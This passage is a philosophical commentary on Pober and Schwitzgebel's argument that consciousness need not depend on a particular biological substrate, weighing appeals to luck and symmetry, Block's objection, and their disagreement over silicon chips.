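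The appeal to luck is the weakest part of this argument. Only conscious beings can wonder whether they were lucky to be conscious, so even if just 2% of species were conscious, everyone asking the question would belong to that 2%, and finding ourselves there wouldn't be surprising. The argument is stronger when it relies on symmetry. If two species are equally sophisticated, we need a reason to say that only one of them has experience, and an unfamiliar set of amino acids doesn't seem like much of a reason. Block would disagree, because he thinks we can attribute consciousness to other beings only by extrapolating from ourselves, and we don't know whether to extrapolate from what our brains compute or from how they do it.

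Even if the argument works, it wouldn't reassure someone considering replacing their own brain. That person wants to keep human experience, preferably their own, but Pober and Schwitzgebel allow that human experience might depend on details that only something very like a neuron could reproduce.

Pober and Schwitzgebel disagree about whether silicon chips could support consciousness. Pober thinks we should assume that current computer chips can't until we have some reason to think they can, and that an argument about alien chemistry doesn't provide one. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we accept that our own substrate isn't required for consciousness, we have no good reason to exclude silicon in particular, as long as it can support sufficiently sophisticated behaviour.
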